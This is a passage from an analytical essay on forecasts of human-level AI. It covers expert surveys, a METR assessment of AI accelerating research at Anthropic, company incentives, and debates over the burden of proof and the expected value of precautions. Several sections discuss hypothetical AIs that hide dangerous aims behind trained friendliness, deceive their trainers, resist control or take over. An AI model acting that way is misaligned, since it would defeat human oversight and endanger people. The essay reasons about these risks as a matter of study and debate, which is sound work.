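The survey question was about a method rather than a date, so the result doesn't show that most experts think AGI is far away, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which one respondent might call scaling up and another might call something new.

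In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

These dates are much later than many people in AI companies expect, but they still fall within a few decades, which is enough for the nearness claim. The condition makes them earlier, since it excludes the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never. The word "every" makes them later, because one occupation where machines lag is enough to delay the milestone, and a machine could be dangerous long before it was better than top professionals at all of them. The panel also answered before the autumn's proofs, and the institute's earlier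 forecasters had badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

Wording can change AI researchers' forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

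### The pace of research at Anthropic

Outside experts also have to guess at what is happening inside the companies. METR got an unusually close look in late 2026, when its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff over about eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A combined index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration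 to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

This weakens Newport's objection that appeals to self-improvement are a sleight of hand, because AI is now measurably helping to build its successors. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

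The figure also has the weaknesses of the scores it comes from. If models improve faster on tasks that a computer can grade than on messier ones, the index exaggerates how fast they are improving overall, as METR acknowledges. "Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down, and nobody has shown that it does.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. But people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Even if the twelvefold gain is real, it could be compatible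 with a doubled pace of development, because working faster does not shorten the wait for experiments.

### Who gains from a high or a low estimate?

METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies give it access to their models. Anthropic could still remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot check the report's conclusion.

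Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and investors pay more for a company whose technology is improving quickly. Warnings that a product might take over the world also imply that it is powerful. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) argues that the AI industry has built a culture of overpromising on vague ideas such as AGI, and that institutes that study AI's dangers help it by spreading the same speculation.

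The same company can also gain from a low estimate. Anthropic's safety policy imposes extra obligations when AI speeds up research past certain thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also said the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration. Other companies have their own reasons to avoid alarm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for in September, and a slowdown would probably mean fewer orders for chips.

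A company's profit motive is a reason to give more weight to measurements it cannot easily control, such as private tests with human judges. But a company that profits from a claim may still be right, so pointing out its motive cannot replace the measurements.

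## How much has to be shown before the assumption can guide decisions?

Estimates of how close machines are to outthinking people may stay uncertain for years, but governments have to decide in the meantime whether to restrict the technology, prepare for it or leave it alone. Their decision depends on how strong the case for machine intelligence has to be before anyone acts on it, and on whether the burden of proof falls on those who say such machines are coming or on those who deny it.

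### Is the argument only conditional?

Davies (2025), in *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never argue that machines will be intelligent. He quotes them as writing that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", that humanity's knowledge of how intelligence works is "dismal", and that OpenAI's model o1 is in some sense shallower than a twelve-year-old. So they think computers are not smart now and nobody knows how to make them smart, yet they are sure that smart computers are coming. Davies wanted them to examine what AI does, which in his view is to find and reproduce correlations, and to ask whether this could lead to innovation.

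Alexander Herwix replied in the comments that Davies was attacking a straw man, because the thesis is about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares never claim to know how to build it. Herwix thought it would be ironic for a book against building these machines to include instructions. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, answered that the book's purpose is to argue for a global moratorium, which makes sense only if superintelligence is likely and close. Bouchard added that Yudkowsky often hints that it is close, as in a 2023 talk where he guessed that it would take "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", the network design behind today's language models.

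Herwix is right about the title, since a conditional such as "If the dam breaks, the village will flood" can be true even if the dam never breaks. But nobody would evacuate the village because of that sentence alone, and Bouchard is right that a policy also needs some reason to think the dam might break. Bouchard asks for too much, though, in requiring that the event be both likely and soon. Villagers might sensibly leave because of a 5 per cent chance of a flood, and if a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, work on it has to start ten years before it is needed.

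In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument, so it was fair of Davies to look in the book for support for the premise. The online supplement states the premise openly in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, where they write that their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly.

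Yudkowsky and Soares base this expectation on the field's record in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* For decades computers could hardly tell a cat from a car, until a neural network called AlexNet succeeded in 2012. Computers could not beat the best Go players until 2016, and chatbots were poor at conversation until GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that researchers will "probably surmount" any remaining obstacles, especially as private investment in AI was more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012.

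Another page, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, is about how far machines could surpass people. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neuron firing, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, provided somebody had found the right computation.

Davies is therefore wrong that they present no argument. But they argue from past success, and all their examples are obstacles that researchers overcame. A list of problems on which AI researchers are still stuck would be less encouraging. The record supports "probably" better than the "predictably" that Davies quotes. *Book Review* quotes more of that passage, in which Yudkowsky and Soares recall the message that their institute was the first organised group to put out. They also wrote that in mid-2025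 models struggled with long-term planning, even in a Pokémon game, and that the companies were likely to find designs that did better. The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent suggests that the companies have at least made progress.

### Who has to prove what?

Herwix told Davies that the burden was now on him to show that there was nothing to worry about. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) put most of the burden on the other side. They distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it probably will, and say the first group has a formidable amount to prove: that intelligence does not need biology, that people can make reliable long-term forecasts, and that innovation will keep accelerating.

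Sceptics make assumptions about the future too. Theodore Modis, a critic of the idea that technology grows exponentially, argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini note that internet use in the United States is now about 92 per cent. Modis had said that his figure was only notional, but the example shows that expecting growth to level off soon is also a forecast.

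Fisher and Severini also cite an estimate that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years. If it halved in AI between 2012 and 2025 while research effort grew twentyfold, as private investment did, the field would still have been advancing ten times as fast in 2025 as in 2012. Diminishing returns slow a field only when spending no longer grows fast enough to offset them, which will presumably happen at some point.

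The claims "AGI will arrive by 2045" and "AGI will never arrive" both need support. Davies needs less support for his claim that one book makes a poor case for machine intelligence. But if he is right, readers should only go back to what they believed before reading it, because a poor case for machine intelligence is not evidence against it.

How much proof a decision needs depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because punishing an innocent person is a terrible mistake. Drug regulators instead require a company to show that its medicine is safe before anyone may buy it. Which model suits AI better depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and no general rule about the burden of proof can settle that.

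More facts about present machines may not settle the question either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises of arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about what would cause what and what would happen, and rarely about current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. Speakers left about a third of the causal premises in the whole collection unstated, which makes those premises hard to check. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample, but the same pattern appears in the exchange between Herwix and Bouchard.

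### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Some critics think that forecasts of machine intelligence are impossible in principle. They rely on an argument that the philosopher Karl Popper gave in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
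3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.

Popper defended the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Anyone who clearly understood in 1957 what it would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery. Mises Wire also treats this as the step on which the whole argument depends. Deutsch's followers apply the argument to AI. They say that if AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, extending a trend line towards it is prophecy.

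The second step is true of the content of a discovery but not of everything about it. On Friday nobody knows the winning numbers in Saturday's lottery, but anyone can predict that the organisers will have announced them by Sunday. In early 2026 nobody could have written out the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed that November, but somebody could have predicted without contradiction that a machine would help to find one that year. Someone forecasting capabilities likewise predicts what machines will be able to do, and doesn't need to know how engineers will achieve it.

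Such forecasts can still be bad. A trend is a better guide when progress comes from many small discoveries, because missing any one of them doesn't matter much. If Deutsch is right that AGI has to wait for a single philosophical breakthrough, no trend in test scores can show when it will come. But that conclusion depends on Deutsch's theory of creativity, and Popper's argument alone does not support it.

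Popper said that he had not refuted every kind of social prediction, and he allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has this form, so his argument does not refute it, although the claim still needs evidence.

The argument counts just as much against confident predictions of safety. The claims that no machine will outthink people this century and that AI will always remain a tool are also predictions about what people will discover. If nobody can foresee the breakthrough that AGI needs, nobody can rule it out for next year. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the *New York Times*, which estimated in October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, that developing a flying machine might take between one and ten million years.

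### Can anything count against the warning?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that no observation seems able to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that AIs trained by present methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. When told that today's models are mostly friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the models were trained to seem friendly, whatever is inside them. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without evidence of a plot.

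This objection concerns what machines will want, so it challenges the third of Grace's steps but not the first. Barnett and colleagues themselves expect that there will be AIs that can resist control in some circumstances.

However, the assumption that a machine could match human intelligence is also hard to test. One such machine would prove it, but no number of failures could refute it, since the next attempt might succeed. For the same reason, the claim that no machine will ever match human intelligence can be refuted but never proved. Claims are easy to prove or refute only when they specify a date or a definite task, as Herbert Simon's did. Critics can also avoid tests by deciding after each success that the task never required intelligence. The main evidence that a machine could match human intelligence is that brains exist, so these problems with testing don't make the assumption false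 or unreasonable.

When somebody reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers answered its charge of unfalsifiability. One argued that logical arguments are evidence too. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive the people training it, that is a reason to worry that a more capable model will think of it as well. Another said that a machine's preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. This is a good answer to one of the essay's main points, that the misbehaviour of real models looks human. The essay's own example is a chatbot that praised Hitler, who was dangerous even though his preferences were human.

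The cookie comparison is weak because people have eaten colleagues' cookies millions of times and know how rarely anyone dies, whereas nobody has such experience with superintelligence. But the complaint behind it is partly right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone sees a 50 per cent chance that present training methods produce dangerous hidden aims. She then learns that today's models mostly behave well. If she thought this was 80 per cent likely if the methods produce such aims and 95 per cent likely if they don't, her confidence that they do should fall only to 46 per cent. If she had put the first figure at 20 per cent and kept the second at 95, her confidence should fall to 17 per cent.

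It matters what the theory implied before anyone had seen the models, but Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares made no clear prediction. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. Very high confidence about AI should come with similarly specific predictions. According to *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Yudkowsky has put the odds of extinction at 99.5 per cent and Soares puts them above 95 per cent. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say only that the title of their book does not express complete certainty.

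Writers also disagree about whether the decisive evidence would come in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will have to get a superintelligence's aims right on the first try, because any earlier system would be too weak to be a real test and the superintelligence itself would be too strong to correct. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world, and that AIs could spend years in a similar position while people fixed their faults.

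Gradual improvement in AI can still have a sudden effect. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.99, about one neutron in 23,000 is left after a thousand generations. If it is 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start. Nobody knows whether AI has a threshold like this. A government can wait for warning signs and lose little if there is no threshold, but waiting could be the worst thing to do if there is one.

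### From a probability to a policy

The numbers in the next example are invented and serve only to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose Maya has read a proof that AGI is impossible and is 90 per cent sure that it is sound. Without the proof, she would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century. Her estimate should now be

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

She should still give AGI a 5 per cent chance, because she might be wrong about the proof. Being 90 per cent sure of the proof is also generous, since it has to be valid and cover every kind of machine that people might build. The arguments from Gödel's theorem and from intractability do not meet that standard.

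Whether 5 per cent is enough to act on depends on what would follow. Suppose Maya also thinks that AGI would have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and that some policy would cut that chance by a fifth. The policy then reduces the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in a thousand. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the policy saves eight million lives on average. For a government willing to spend $1 million to save a life, the policy is worth up to $8 trillion. The table shows how the result changes with her confidence in the proof and the size of the catastrophe.

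| Confidence in the proof | Chance of AGI | Worth of the policy if everyone would die | Worth of the policy if one million people would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $80 trillion | $10 billion |
| 90% | 5% | $8 trillion | $1 billion |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | $80 billion | $10 million |

A $500 million monitoring programme with this effect would be worth funding in every case except the last one in the bottom row. A moratorium that cost $20 trillion in lost growth and delayed medicines would be worth it only in the first case in the top row, unless it removed much more of the danger. Maya's proof is therefore a fairly good reason to oppose a moratorium but a poor one to oppose monitoring.

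Her opinion about the rest of the argument matters at least as much. If she agreed with Soares that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent instead of 10, the same policy would be worth $76 trillion even with only a 5 per cent chance of AGI. She could then support a moratorium while being 90 per cent sure that nobody can build AGI. Someone who was certain that AGI was coming, but gave it a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, would value the policy at $1.6 trillion and should oppose a moratorium at that price.

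Critics reply that anyone can justify anything by multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that any plausible risk of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. But the same argument would justify spending any amount to make any one plausible route to extinction very slightly less likely, which would leave nothing for the others.

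A chance of 5 per cent is not small in Pascal's sense, however. It is the chance of rolling a particular number on a twenty-sided die, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. People also take precautions against much smaller risks. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking adds a risk of perhaps eight in a million. That risk is easy to ignore once, but someone who crossed that way every day for fifty years would run a total risk of about 14 per cent.

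The critics' stronger objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Hájek and Jackson discuss what happens to Pascal's wager when the probabilities are imprecise or undefined, and Maya's 50 per cent is certainly imprecise. If she could defend anything from 1 to 90 per cent, then her estimate after reading the proof could be anywhere from 0.1 to 9 per cent, and the policy could be worth between $160 billion and $14.4 trillion. The cheap programme is worth its cost at both ends of that range, but the calculation doesn't settle whether a policy that costs a few trillion dollars is.

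Expensive policies can also carry small risks of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would enforce a halt by bombing data centres if necessary, and bombing another country's data centre could start a war. A long halt might delay a vaccine that people turn out to need. Anyone who counts every remote danger of building AI has to count these too. Not everyone who accepts the assumption will choose caution, either. Fisher and Severini point out that the belief that AI will transform society puts pressure on people to build it first, so a government that came to accept the assumption might speed up its AI development.

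Bouchard doubts that even modest precautions would help, because nobody can make a machine safe without knowing what technology will go into it. This is a strong objection to some technical research, though it is weaker if AGI comes from something like present methods. It does not apply to precautions that concern people and institutions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries. It also suggests trying to make sure that the politicians and executives with the most power over the technology are competent and accountable, and accountable politicians would be worth having even if nobody ever built AGI.
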